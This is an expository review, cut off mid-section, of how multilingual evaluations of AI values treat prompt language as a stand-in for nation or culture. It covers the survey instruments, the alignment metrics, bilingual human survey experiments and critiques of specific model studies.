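# Treating prompt language as culture or nation in multilingual evaluations of AI values

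## What a multilingual value evaluation measures

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They reply in dozens of languages, and people consult them about marriage, religion, work and politics. Since the early 2020s researchers have tried to establish whose values the replies resemble, mostly by giving a model a social science questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered and comparing its answers with theirs. A multilingual value evaluation repeats this in several languages.

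Many of these studies use the language of a question as a proxy for a nation. They treat a model's answers to Hindi questions as Indian, and its answers to Arabic questions as Egyptian or simply Arab. This is convenient because each language then has one set of human answers for comparison. But English, Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries, and many countries use several languages. Changing the language of a question also changes more than its audience.

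The prompt language is the language in which researchers question the model. The reference population is the group of people whose survey answers they compare with the model's. A study relies on a language proxy when it uses a prompt language to stand for one reference population, usually the people of one country. A language effect is the change in a model's answers when only the prompt language changes. Cultural alignment is how closely the model's answers match those of a reference population. A model can show a large language effect without any gain in cultural alignment.

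### The two questionnaires

Most of the human answers come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and runs in waves of about five years. The seventh and latest completed wave covers 2017 to 2022. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) describes the survey as having 294 questions, with scales ranging from yes or no to ten points, and results published by country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) combines the WVS with its European sister survey to cover 92 countries, with samples that are nationally representative for gender, age, education and religion. That paper puts "ground truth" in quotation marks, which is sensible because survey researchers debate how well answers compare across countries.

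The other common instrument is the Values Survey Module of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which grew out of questionnaires for the employees of one large international company. It has 24 questions on five-point scales. Simple formulas combine the answers, four questions at a time, into scores on six dimensions, including individualism against collectivism and "power distance", roughly the acceptance of hierarchy. Published scores exist for over 100 countries and regions, but they include a constant that Hofstede's team does not report, so researchers can compare patterns of scores but not a model's absolute score with a country's. Some questions also suit a machine badly, such as one about the respondent's state of health. When models gave no usable answer to such items, *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) entered a neutral 3 out of 5, according to Bulté and Rigouts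 Terryn.

### From a survey question to a score

An evaluator starts by choosing survey questions. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, kept 101 questions from the WVS and dropped those about national parties, the respondent's neighbourhood, or the respondent's own health and happiness. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used all 24 of Hofstede's questions and 39 from the WVS. They chose ten of the 39 because human answers to them vary especially widely between countries, so they thought language effects would most likely appear there. This is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but it makes those ten questions a poor basis for estimating the effect's average size.

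The next step is translation. Official versions of the WVS questions existed for all eleven languages in the study by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn. For the Hofstede items without an official version and the added instructions, they used machine translation, which first-language speakers then corrected. Even official versions can differ in meaning. "Having casual sex" in the English questionnaire becomes sex outside a formal marital relationship in the Arabic one.

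The prompt has to include more than the survey question. Models often reply with a paragraph about having no opinions, so Bulté and Rigouts Terryn added a request for a single number on the scale. They also opened a new conversation for each question and ran every prompt twelve times under slightly different settings. They found that the prompt has to specify who is answering, too. Without an instruction to reply as a human, GPT-4 rated leisure time either "very important" or "not at all important", the latter with the explanation that an artificial intelligence does not need leisure. An average of those replies would not describe any respondent, and the researchers left this variant out of nearly all their analyses.

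The evaluator then turns the replies into a distribution, the share of replies that falls on each answer option, and sets aside refusals and evasions. Comparison with the human distribution is the last step. The measures differ from study to study, and some researchers use correlations instead of distances, but a generic alignment score captures the idea:

A(L, C) = 1 − d( M(L), H(C) )

M(L) is the distribution of the model's answers in prompt language L. H(C) is the distribution of human answers in reference population C, usually a country. The distance d between them ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they are as far apart as the scale allows. The evaluator computes d for each question and averages the results.

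Wedgwood and colleagues use two distances of this kind. For answers with no natural order, they use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For ordered answers, they use the normalised Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. If a model always says "agree" and a population always says "strongly agree" on a four-point scale, the normalised Wasserstein distance between them is one third, while the total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

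The 21,008 replies in that study work out at one per question, country, model and style of prompt, so each score compares a single answer with the distribution of answers in a whole population. If 62% of people choose an option and the model chooses it too, the total variation distance is still 0.38. The best possible raw score is therefore better for populations that agree more among themselves. Wedgwood and colleagues avoid much of this problem by measuring changes in distance to the same population.

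### The evaluator chooses the country

The prompt is written in language L but doesn't specify country C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "yes" to a Spanish question 70% of the time, while 65% of people in one Spanish-speaking country say yes and 40% in another. The alignment score is 0.95 against the first country and 0.70 against the second, for the same replies to the same prompt. Whether the model is reported as well or badly aligned "in Spanish" therefore depends on which country's survey results the evaluator chose for comparison.

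Researchers have chosen the reference population for a language in several ways. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) compares the model's answers in a language *l* with the human result "in the culture of a language l", using one letter for both language and culture. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) pairs each of 20 countries with its mainstream or official language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn match languages to countries by number of first-language speakers, which pairs Portuguese with Brazil and English with the United States. Their reference population for Arabic changes with the questionnaire, from Egypt for the WVS to the Arab countries together for Hofstede, who merges them.

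Another solution is to group human survey answers by interview language, the language in which the respondent answered. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) groups WVS answers this way. Wedgwood and colleagues do the same for prompts that name no country. When a prompt names a country, they use only respondents interviewed in the prompt's language in that country. Their selection pairs French with Canada. Grouping by interview language at least matches a language with a language, but the make-up of each group depends on where the survey used that language.

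A language effect can be measured without a reference population. It is the distance between two sets of the model's own answers, S = d(M(L), M(English)). The gain in cultural alignment from switching language is A(L, C) − A(English, C). Because both distances above obey the triangle inequality, this gain must lie between −S and +S, but S does not otherwise constrain it. When Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language, the models' answers moved, but mostly neither toward nor away from those of people interviewed in those languages. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.137 on average, while its alignment with those people changed by −0.005. For Qwen3-235B, the answers moved by 0.128 and alignment changed by −0.034. Claude Sonnet 4.6's alignment also fell slightly, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose, by 0.012.

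### The faulty inference

The reasoning behind the language proxy, which papers seldom spell out, has three steps:

1. The model's answers changed when the prompt language changed.
2. The language belongs to a people.
3. So in that language the model expresses that people's values.

The opening observation may be sound, but the figures above show that it doesn't indicate direction. The claim that a language belongs to a people is roughly right for Japanese but badly wrong for English. The conclusion would not follow even for Japanese, because changing the language can alter a model's answers for reasons unrelated to Japan.

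"Belongs to a people" also involves two separate substitutions, and one of them puts a nation in place of a language. In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) object that one language serves many cultures and one culture can use several languages. Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, shows the effect on a benchmark of over 8,000 true-or-false statements about "the Arabic culture", which its makers generated with a GPT model. The benchmark marks as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés. A model that answers "true" would lose the point, even though not all Arab countries expect men and women to sit apart.

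The other substitution equates culture with nation. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of culturally specific tests, uses country as a proxy for culture but acknowledges that class, gender, religion and ethnicity cut across any national baseline. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also equate the two, which they call a "gross simplification" but defend as a bird's-eye view. Researchers disagree about how much the simplification matters.

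Letting one country represent a language and letting one average represent a country are different errors, and they need different fixes. If an evaluation uses Egypt to represent Arabic speakers, the evaluator can add Morocco and Jordan. But adding countries doesn't show how Egypt's Muslims differ from its Christians, or its old from its young. For that, the evaluator has to look at the spread of answers within Egypt, which a single national average discards.

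### Other causes of a language effect

A model's answers may differ between languages because it learns each language from different texts. Of the possible explanations, this one comes closest to supporting the inference from language to culture. If Hindi texts tend to favor one view of divorce, the model's answers in Hindi may favor it too. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested everyday requests for advice in six languages, including English and Swahili, with another model as judge, and found that the language of the request affected which cultural context the answer drew on. However, the people who write in a language online come from every country that uses it, and they are not a representative sample of any nation.

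The finding is also consistent with the model inferring the user's background from the prompt language. A message in Hindi is decent evidence that its writer is Indian, and developers train chat models to adapt their answers to the user. If this explanation is right, the Hindi answer predicts what an Indian user would find fitting, and the model might be just as likely to give it in English after reading "I am from India".

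Translation can also make a model's answers differ between languages, since anyone will answer a question differently if its meaning has changed. Weaker competence in a language can have the same effect. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* reports that differences in the values models express correlate with differences in the quality of their text. A similar correlation across prompt languages would not be enough to show that weaker competence changes the answers, because a language in which a model writes poorly usually has less training text, and probably different training text as well.

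Refusals are a more mechanical cause of differences between languages. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked GPT-4o to reply simply as a human, it gave a valid answer to 99.8% of English prompts and 72.3% of Farsi ones. Refusals also cluster on particular questions. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, which used only English prompts, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings. Those are among the items on which countries differ most, so a model that skips them in one language and answers them in another will appear to have changed its values.

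The way refusals are counted can greatly change the results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on Swiss popular votes in the country's four national languages. A model from the French company Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh. But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no would lower the 82% to about 48%.

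That leaves noise, meaning variation that appears with no change of language. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. Nguyen and Ahmad built a noise-to-signal ratio for each pair of model and question:

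NSR = (variation across random seeds + variation across rewordings) / variation between models

The ratio of the two kinds of noise, added together, to the spread between models exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid pairs. This ratio tests whether one model differs reliably from another, but it doesn't directly measure differences between countries. Adding the two kinds of noise also gives a larger figure than the usual root of summed squares, which would have flagged fewer pairs. Even so, changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on a standard map of world values, about as far as some countries lie from each other.

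Noise doesn't explain every difference between languages, though. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* found that answers were fairly stable when prompts were reworded within a language but differed notably across languages. On the Swiss votes, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Mistral's model. After correction for multiple tests, only Mistral's model and Llama showed significant language effects. How much of a language effect is noise depends on the model and the questions, so each study has to measure it.

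The causes make different predictions, which gives experimenters something to work with:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Different training texts | The effect survives a stated country and a checked translation, and it changes when developers alter the training texts in that language |
| A guess about the user | An English prompt that names the country produces the same shift; naming the same country in both languages shrinks the gap |
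| Translation | A second, independent translation into the same language shifts the answers as much |
| Weaker competence | The effect grows as the model's general skill in the language falls, and factual questions in the same format go wrong too |
| Refusals | The effect disappears on questions that the model answers in every language |
| Noise | Repeated runs and rewordings within one language vary as much as answers across languages |

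No single design covers the whole table. The most useful is the crossed design, which tests every combination of language and country cue (words in the prompt such as "I am from India"). *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared advice in English and in local languages with the same country named in both, and found that the language effects ran in opposite directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper is a single-author preprint that relies on other models to score the advice. If the result holds, it is a problem for using language as a proxy for culture or nation, because both models were tested on the same languages and countries, so the direction of the shift cannot come from the language alone. A crossed design cannot separate the effects of training texts, translation and competence, because all three still vary with language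 when the country is fixed. Oh and colleagues suspect that culture and language may sometimes be inseparable as causes, and they may well be right about existing models whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect.

### Resemblance and holding values

Even if an evaluator rules out every rival cause, a close match between a model's Turkish answers and Turkish survey answers shows only that the two are similar. A program that always picked the middle of the scale would also have an alignment score for every country, and it would score highest for the population whose answers clustered most closely around the middle. All ten models in the study by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn behaved somewhat like this program, giving fairly neutral replies on most topics.

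Saying that a model holds a population's values makes a claim about how it behaves across situations, including those without a numbered scale. Nguyen and Ahmad use a distinction from psychological testing. An instrument is reliable if it gives consistent readings and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Stable answers to the WVS would establish only reliability. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) adds that the WVS and similar scales were made to capture human patterns of thought, and may miss whatever a model has in their place.

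The distance between two distributions cannot show whether a model ought to match a population. Wedgwood and colleagues state that a positive score does not make a model correct or the survey answers a social ideal. When a survey finds that a majority in some country thinks homosexuality is never justifiable, a model that moves towards that answer scores higher, but it moves away from the dissenting minority the survey also recorded.

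## Human surveys that changed only the questionnaire's language

Psychologists have studied the effect of a questionnaire's language since the late 1960s by surveying people who read two languages. Comparing Danish students' answers in Danish and English isolates this effect better than comparing Danes with Britons, because the population stays the same.

Researchers call it cultural accommodation when bilinguals shift toward the values associated with the questionnaire's language. They call it ethnic affirmation when a questionnaire in another group's language makes respondents express their own group's values more strongly.

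### Opposite shifts in Hong Kong

The terms "ethnic affirmation" and "cross-cultural accommodation" go back to work on Chinese bilinguals by the psychologists Michael Harris Bond and Kuo-Shu Yang. Their paper *Ethnic Affirmation versus Cross-cultural Accommodation* (1982) compared the answers of Hong Kong bilinguals who received a questionnaire in English with those of others who received it in Chinese. Answers to the English version were more Western on some items and more Chinese on others. The more important the value, the less the answers differed between the two languages.

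This early result complicates attempts to infer culture from language. If English makes some answers more Western and others more Chinese, the average shift across a questionnaire can be near zero even when many answers change. And if important values shift least, the questionnaire's language has the least effect on the answers that best characterize a people. That second point rests on one study in Hong Kong, though, which was an unusual setting because it was a British colony at the time. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, notes that most early studies took place where one might expect ethnic tension around English, including South Africa and minority communities in the United States. Such tension could affect the results, because people who resent a language may answer defiantly when surveyed in it.

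### Random assignment in 24 countries

Anne-Wil Harzing, a management researcher, studied the effect of questionnaire language in countries without that history, and on a much larger scale. Her 2005 paper, *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, covers 3,419 business students in 24 countries, including Denmark, Greece, Chile, India and Japan. Half of the students in each country answered in English and half in their native language. The questionnaire had 68 items: 42 about cultural values such as hard work, hierarchy and self-reliance, 18 about the ideal job, and eight about why students choose particular optional courses. She included the course questions as a neutral comparison because she expected language to have no systematic effect on the answers.

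The students could not choose their language, which makes the study an experiment. An earlier study of Hong Kong managers, by Ralston, Cunniff and Gustafson (1995), shows what can go wrong otherwise. It found a language effect in the direction of accommodation, but Harzing noticed from its descriptive figures that the managers who answered in English also resembled American managers more closely in age, years of employment, rank and company size. Any of these similarities might have brought their answers closer to American ones.

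Random assignment within a country deals with this problem. If chance decides which students in a Polish lecture hall receive the English version, the two halves should have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and opinions, and even of characteristics nobody thought to measure, apart from chance differences. A difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must then come from the version they received. It needn't come from culture, because the halves also differ in everything else that comes with the language, such as the translation and how well the students know the language they are answering in.

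In most countries the English and native-language versions went out in the same class, but in others they went to different classes. In Germany they went to different year groups, almost three years apart in age, according to Harzing's report on the first 14 countries. She controlled for age, gender and how often the students read English. She also asked students how typical they thought their views were of people in the country where they were born, and found no significant difference between the language groups in any of the 24 countries. One question is a weak check with only about 50 students per version in most countries. Still, no earlier study of this kind had matched its respondents so closely across so many countries.

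To measure how far the countries differed, Harzing calculated an F-value for each item, separately for the two versions:

F = variation between the countries' average answers / variation among students within the same country

Both kinds of variation are scaled so that F would be about 1 if the countries differed only by chance. Higher values mean a student's country makes more difference to the answer. The items below show the range of her results.

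| Item | F, native language | F, English |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal job: serving one's country | 30.3 | 15.5 |
| Ideal job: challenging work | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| Value: giving up enjoyment to achieve something important | 19.1 | 3.4 |
| Optional course: a high mark is likely | 16.9 | 15.7 |
| Value: a hierarchy of authority is the best form of organization | 11.3 | 12.6 |

Differences between countries were larger in the native language on all but four of the 68 items, and the gap between the versions was statistically significant for 58 items. Only one of the four exceptions was significant, an item about satisfying one's own needs before thinking of others. The mean of the published F-values is 43% lower in English for the value items, 42% lower for the job items and 32% lower for the course items, which were meant to be neutral. The course items were therefore less neutral than intended. A student's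 reasons for taking a course may depend on what a lecturer or a good mark means in that country, and a researcher cannot always tell in advance which questions have cultural content.

However, people from different countries, such as Denmark and India, still answered differently when they read the same English questions. The F-value for the English version never fell below 2.4, and the differences between countries remained significant overall.

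### Accommodation or caution

A lower F-value means that answers from different countries became harder to tell apart, which could happen without any shift toward the culture of English speakers. Students who half understood the English might have answered more haphazardly, which would raise the variation within each country and lower F. To test for accommodation, Harzing needed answers from native English speakers.

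For a 14-country report, one researcher compared three averages for each country: answers in the native language, answers in English, and answers from students in the United Kingdom. She excluded comparisons in which the native-language answers did not differ from the British ones, because these could not show accommodation, a shift toward British answers when the questionnaire is in English. That left 106 comparisons on scales for values, jobs and courses. The questionnaire's language made a significant difference in 46 of them, and in 42 of those 46 the difference fitted accommodation. In 32 of those 42, the English-language answers were statistically indistinguishable from the British ones.

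The four exceptions look like ethnic affirmation. Mexican students who answered in Spanish put more weight on thinking before acting than British students did, and those who answered in English put still more. In Chile and Russia, students who answered in English attached more importance to a job that serves others or the country than those who answered in their own language, which took them further from the British average. Harzing also reports no language effect on the value scales in Germany or Greece. But in her figures, the Greek students' answers in Greek did not differ from the British answers on any of the six scales, so no effect could have appeared there, and in Germany one could have appeared on only two scales.

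The 42 out of 46 probably overstates how dominant accommodation was, because Harzing kept only the comparisons in which the native-language group differed clearly from the British group. Some of these gaps will have been partly luck, and a second group of students from the same country would tend to land nearer the British average whatever language it answered in. Luck alone can hardly explain 46 significant differences in 106 comparisons, however. The British group was also younger than most of the others and was the only group of native English speakers, which Harzing calls an important limitation of her study. Relying on this group is also an example of the language proxy this report examines, since students from one country stand for the culture of English.

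*Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) offers a different explanation. People who lack confidence in a foreign language may choose the middle of the scale because they aren't sure of the wording. If students everywhere do this in English, their countries will look more alike even though nobody has taken on English-speaking values. Harzing had already found that students with better English gave fewer middle answers and more extreme ones. However, her 14-country analysis still found accommodation after adjusting each student's answers for how that student used the scale, which should remove some of this effect, so both processes were probably at work.

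If caution is part of the cause, changing the answer format should weaken the effect of language. Harzing and colleagues therefore ran a second project with MBA students, using seven-point scales instead of five-point ones and adding short management scenarios for which students ranked their three preferred solutions. *Language effects in international mail surveys* (Harzing, 2022) reports that English reduced the differences between countries less on seven-point scales than on five-point ones, and very little when students ranked solutions. Only a quarter of the solutions showed a significant reduction. The difference between the two scales may not be due to format alone, because the MBA students were on average about ten years older than the undergraduates who had used five-point scales, and may have had better English. This doesn't affect the comparison between rankings and seven-point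 scales, since the same MBA students answered both kinds of question. *Standardization and contextualization* (Zander, Mockaitis and colleagues, 2011) looked at the leadership scenarios more closely in 17 countries and found that the choice between English and the native language hardly mattered, while country still did.

So the language effect in humans depends partly on the form of the question. It is largest for short statements that people rate on a scale, and most evaluations of AI values use this kind of item.

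### The same person in two languages

Giving each person only one version shows how group averages differ between languages, but not how a particular person's answers would have changed. The alternative is to ask everyone twice, once in each language. Older studies that did this had conflicting results, and Harzing suspected that some respondents remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

Zavala-Rojas (2018), in *Exploring Language Effects in Crosscultural Survey Research*, questioned 255 bilingual members of a Dutch survey panel of migrants and their children. Participants answered political questions in Dutch, then an unrelated questionnaire on topics such as ideal body types and the royal succession, and then the same political questions in their other language. That language was English for 104 of them and Turkish, German, Arabic or Papiamento, a Creole language of the Dutch Caribbean,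 for the rest. The political questions covered trust in parliament, political parties and the police, satisfaction with the government, the economy and democracy, and how much each of these needed to change.

Zavala-Rojas began by testing measurement equivalence, the condition that a question measures the same thing in each language. Most earlier research had assumed it. She treated each attitude, such as trust, as an unobserved quantity that shows itself in three answers, and checked three conditions in turn:

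1. The same answers group together under the same attitude in both languages.
2. A given rise in the attitude raises each answer by the same amount in both.
3. A person with the same attitude gives the same answer in both, apart from random error.

All three held, which makes faulty translation a less likely explanation for any remaining differences, although it can't rule out every fault.

Average answers differed little between the languages. For trust and the need to change institutions, the differences were not significant. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language. A statistical test detected a difference in the satisfaction questions, but it was well below the 0.55 points that Zavala-Rojas had set as the smallest difference worth counting.

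Yet the correlations between the same attitude in the two languages were 0.78 for trust, 0.79 for satisfaction, and 0.64 and 0.71 for the two measures of the need for change. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. Squaring the correlations shows that attitudes in Dutch accounted for 41% to 62% of the variation in the same attitudes in the other language. Some people became more trusting when the language changed and others less, and these shifts largely cancelled out, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have reported that language made almost no difference.

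Zavala-Rojas interprets this as a change of cultural frame, with each language bringing its own associations to mind. The data are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. Everyone answered in Dutch first, so boredom or second thoughts could have changed the later answers. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice in Dutch. If such a group's answers had correlated at 0.95, nearly all of the shortfall would come from language; if they had correlated at 0.80, almost none of it would. There were too few people to analyze the five languages separately, so opposite shifts among Turkish and German speakers, for example, could have canceled out.

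### Refugees who chose their language

Many people who answer surveys in a foreign language learned it late, and perhaps badly, and are not bilingual in any strong sense. Heinritz (2025), in *Mother Tongue or Non-Native Language?*, studied this situation using data from a 2018 survey of refugees in Germany, limited to 1,865 people who had read the questions themselves. He tested three explanations of how language might affect answers.

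The first of these, cognitive load, is the extra mental work of understanding a foreign language, which should slow people down. After adjustment for text length and differences between respondents, people did answer faster in their mother tongue, by 2.44 seconds per item. (Without the adjustment they appeared slower, perhaps because the Arabic questions were longer than the German ones.) Satisficing means putting in just enough effort to give an acceptable answer. Heinritz expected people to satisfice more often in a foreign language, for instance by rounding numbers to the nearest five, but found no difference after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics.

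Language-dependent memory is the explanation that concerns values. People absorb most social norms in childhood, in their mother tongue, and according to this theory that language brings them to mind most strongly. Heinritz tested it on the Syrians in the sample, the largest national group. On a scale of views about gender roles from 4 (egalitarian) to 16 (traditional), answers in the mother tongue were 0.87 points more traditional. Respondents using their mother tongue were also 3 percentage points more likely to call themselves very religious and 7 points more likely to call themselves quite religious. The effects came from the parents in the survey and were not significant among adolescents.

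These respondents chose their language, whereas random assignment would have shown whether the language itself changed their answers. Syrians with liberal views may be more willing to answer in German, which would produce the same pattern even if the language had no effect. Heinritz replies that the choice seems to depend more on the situation than on the person, since fewer than a quarter of the parents used only one language throughout the survey and its follow-ups. That is a fair point, but a person's German and views can both change over several years in Germany, and the survey did not measure proficiency in every language.

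Even a randomized version would not show why the German questions made the answers less traditional. They might have brought German norms to mind, or they might only have made Syrian norms less vivid. Only the first explanation would support the language proxy, because it would mean that the German language carries German values. A test with a third language could separate the two. If Syrians in Germany gave equally liberal answers in French, distance from the mother tongue would be the better explanation.

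### From bilinguals to models

These studies give the language proxy some support. When answering in English changed the responses of Harzing's students, it usually moved them closer to British answers, and did so more often than random confusion would. If people pick up cultural associations along with a language, a model plausibly picks some up from texts in that language. If a model then gives more individualistic answers in English than in Korean, the difference may well be related to English-speaking culture.

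But the same experiments undermine inferring a population from a language. Within each country, students from the same population answered differently in English than in their native language, and the English answers also differed among the 24 countries. Without country labels, a researcher could not have told which population gave which English answers, and labelling them all British would have been wrong for every student.

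A model is in one respect easier to test in two languages than a bilingual person, because it can answer the same question in separate conversations without remembering its earlier answer or getting bored. This largely removes the problems that Zavala-Rojas faced. In the human surveys, however, researchers could tie the answers to a country. Harzing excluded international students so that each group would represent the country where it studied, and Heinritz knew which of his respondents were Syrian. When a Danish student answers in English, the researcher can still count the answer as evidence about Danes and study how English affected it. A model has no nationality, no childhood in one language and no native-language answer to serve as the baseline. Its English and Danish answers are both outputs of the same system, and neither represents a population that the evaluator could identify.

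## Studies in which prompt language alone stands for a country

Evaluators who let prompt language alone stand for a country can limit the error by choosing languages that each fit one country fairly well, as Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) did with 13 languages in *Probing Pre-trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*. Even with these languages, the study found weak alignment with human moral judgments, according to Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*.

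Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested a chat model made by their employer, Anthropic. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer option. They calculated the model's similarity to a country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between these probabilities and the shares of the country's respondents who chose each option. This distance ignores the order of the options. For the language test, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the translations.

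The model's answers in English were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers in Russian still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. Naming a country in an English prompt did shift the answers toward those of people there.

Durmus and colleagues write in their abstract that prompting in a language does not necessarily make the answers *most* similar to those of its speakers, but in their results section that it does not make them *more* similar. The Russian example supports only the first claim, because similarity to Russia could have risen from 0.60 to 0.65, say, while similarity to the United States stayed at 0.70. Their measure may also have hidden a shift, because a modest change in a model's leaning barely changes the probabilities when nearly all the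 probability is on one option. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

### Languages still paired with countries in 2026

The practice has continued despite poor results and the awkward fit between many languages and countries. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages to test whether models can recognize content with inappropriate values. To show that cultures disagree about this, they first had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 pairs while playing a native of each of ten places. They labeled the places with language codes, using *en* for the United States, *es* for Spain and *ar* for "Arabia countries". They prompted the model to be a native of the country and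 then to adhere strictly to the culture and values of the language. The Arab persona agreed with the German and French ones on fewer than 70% of the pairs.

The prompts in this pilot named the country and asked for replies in English, so the pilot doesn't test the effect of prompt language. But the same pairing reappears when Chen and colleagues explain errors on the benchmark itself. GPT-5.4 had marked down Spanish-language answers on reproductive rights for leaving out opposing views. Chen and colleagues call this a mistake because law and mainstream opinion in Spain have settled the matter. But someone in El Salvador, which bans abortion outright, could ask the same question in the same words. Another Spanish-language item that GPT-5.4 got wrong concerns enforced disappearances in Argentina. Inferring the country from the language works better for Indonesian, because few people outside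 Indonesia write in it. For that language, the human annotators expected answers about forest rights to cite Indonesia's constitution.

Researchers who use prompt language as a proxy for a country can also read meaning into finding no difference between languages. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) took 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and scored agreement with each on Hofstede's six dimensions. They gave the statements in English and Chinese to two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. Most differences between the languages were not statistically significant. The researchers find this potentially concerning and conclude that models have a limited ability to adapt to their users' backgrounds.

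That conclusion assumes that a Chinese prompt signals a Chinese background and that a well-adapted model would respond to that signal. Whether answers should vary by language is a separate dispute. The study also has only 24 statements on long-term orientation and 48 on indulgence, so a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The translations came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

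The statistically significant differences are no better as evidence of cultural fit. On a scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek's score for acceptance of hierarchy fell from −0.22 in English to −0.43 in Chinese, even though Chinese people score higher on this dimension than Americans do.

Negru and colleagues also report that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. For their main evidence, they compare American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese, using only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. Both the developer and the prompt language differ in that comparison, and leaving out the statements on which the groups agreed makes the groups look further apart than they are.

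### Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English

*Multilingual != Multicultural*, by Jonathan Rystrøm, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale of the Oxford Internet Institute, uses the proxy much more carefully. They asked whether models that handle a language better also match its speakers' values better, and whether answers in a language lean toward its own speakers or toward the United States.

The study uses four languages, chosen partly for how well each fits a single country. Danish and Dutch each come close to belonging to one country, so the study can test where a model's values come from. If they come from the text that a model learns from first, Danish prompts should bring out Danish values, since Danes wrote most of the Danish text. If they come from later training, which relies mainly on English, Danish prompts should bring out American values. Dutch fits slightly less well because most Belgians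 speak it too, but Belgium is missing from the joint data of the WVS and its European sister survey, so the study treats Dutch speakers as people from the Netherlands.

Portuguese and English are not as clearly tied to one country. Portuguese is an official language in several countries. The researchers consider two of them, Portugal and Brazil, whose values differ from each other's and from those of the United States. People speak English in many of the surveyed countries, including Kenya and the United Kingdom.

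The surveys record each respondent's country and interview language, so Rystrøm and colleagues could compare the same model answers with three reference populations: the people of one country, everyone interviewed in a language wherever they live, and all respondents worldwide. This improves on studies that fix one country per language in advance, because the evaluator can see whether the choice of reference population affects the results.

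#### An imagined survey

The researchers asked the models to "imagine surveying 10 random people on topic X" and write out the replies, rather than give their own opinions. They argue that direct questions produce too much agreement and don't resemble how people use chatbots. The topics come from survey questions on the environment, work, family, politics, religion and security. GPT-3.5 translated the prompts, and the researchers checked the translations by hand.

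Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, then labeled each imagined reply as for, against or neither. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own on 91% of 200 test statements. From the labels they calculated what they call a value polarity score, the share of people in favor of something:

Human score = weighted number of respondents in favor / weighted number of respondents who answered

Model score = replies in favor / (replies in favor + replies against)

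If seven imagined people are for, one is against and two are neither, the model's score is 7/8, or 0.875. The survey's weights correct the human score for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample.

This study measures cultural alignment as the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and a population's scores across topics, which compares only how the topics are ranked. If 90% of a population accepts one thing, 60% another and 30% a third, a model with scores of 60%, 40% and 10% has a perfect correlation of 1, although it is far less accepting of all three. The measure therefore would not detect that a model was too strict or too lenient on everything by about the same amount.

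In the imagined survey, the prompt language also suggests whose opinions to report. A request to picture ten random people doesn't specify where they live, and in Danish the obvious answer is Denmark. A Brazilian who had learned Danish would probably picture Danes too, without holding Danish values. Rystrøm and colleagues say the method brings out the model's "latent opinion distribution", but a good match could equally mean that the model inferred the intended population and predicted its opinions with some accuracy.

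#### Better language skills and better alignment

The study covers nine models in three families: Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT "turbo" series. The researchers estimated how alignment changes with a model's multilingual capability, which they took from its results on language benchmarks. In words, their regression is:

Alignment = model's own baseline + a × self-consistency + b × multilingual capability

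The coefficient a can differ between languages, and b can differ for every combination of language and model family. The baseline accounts for the dependence between repeated answers from one model.

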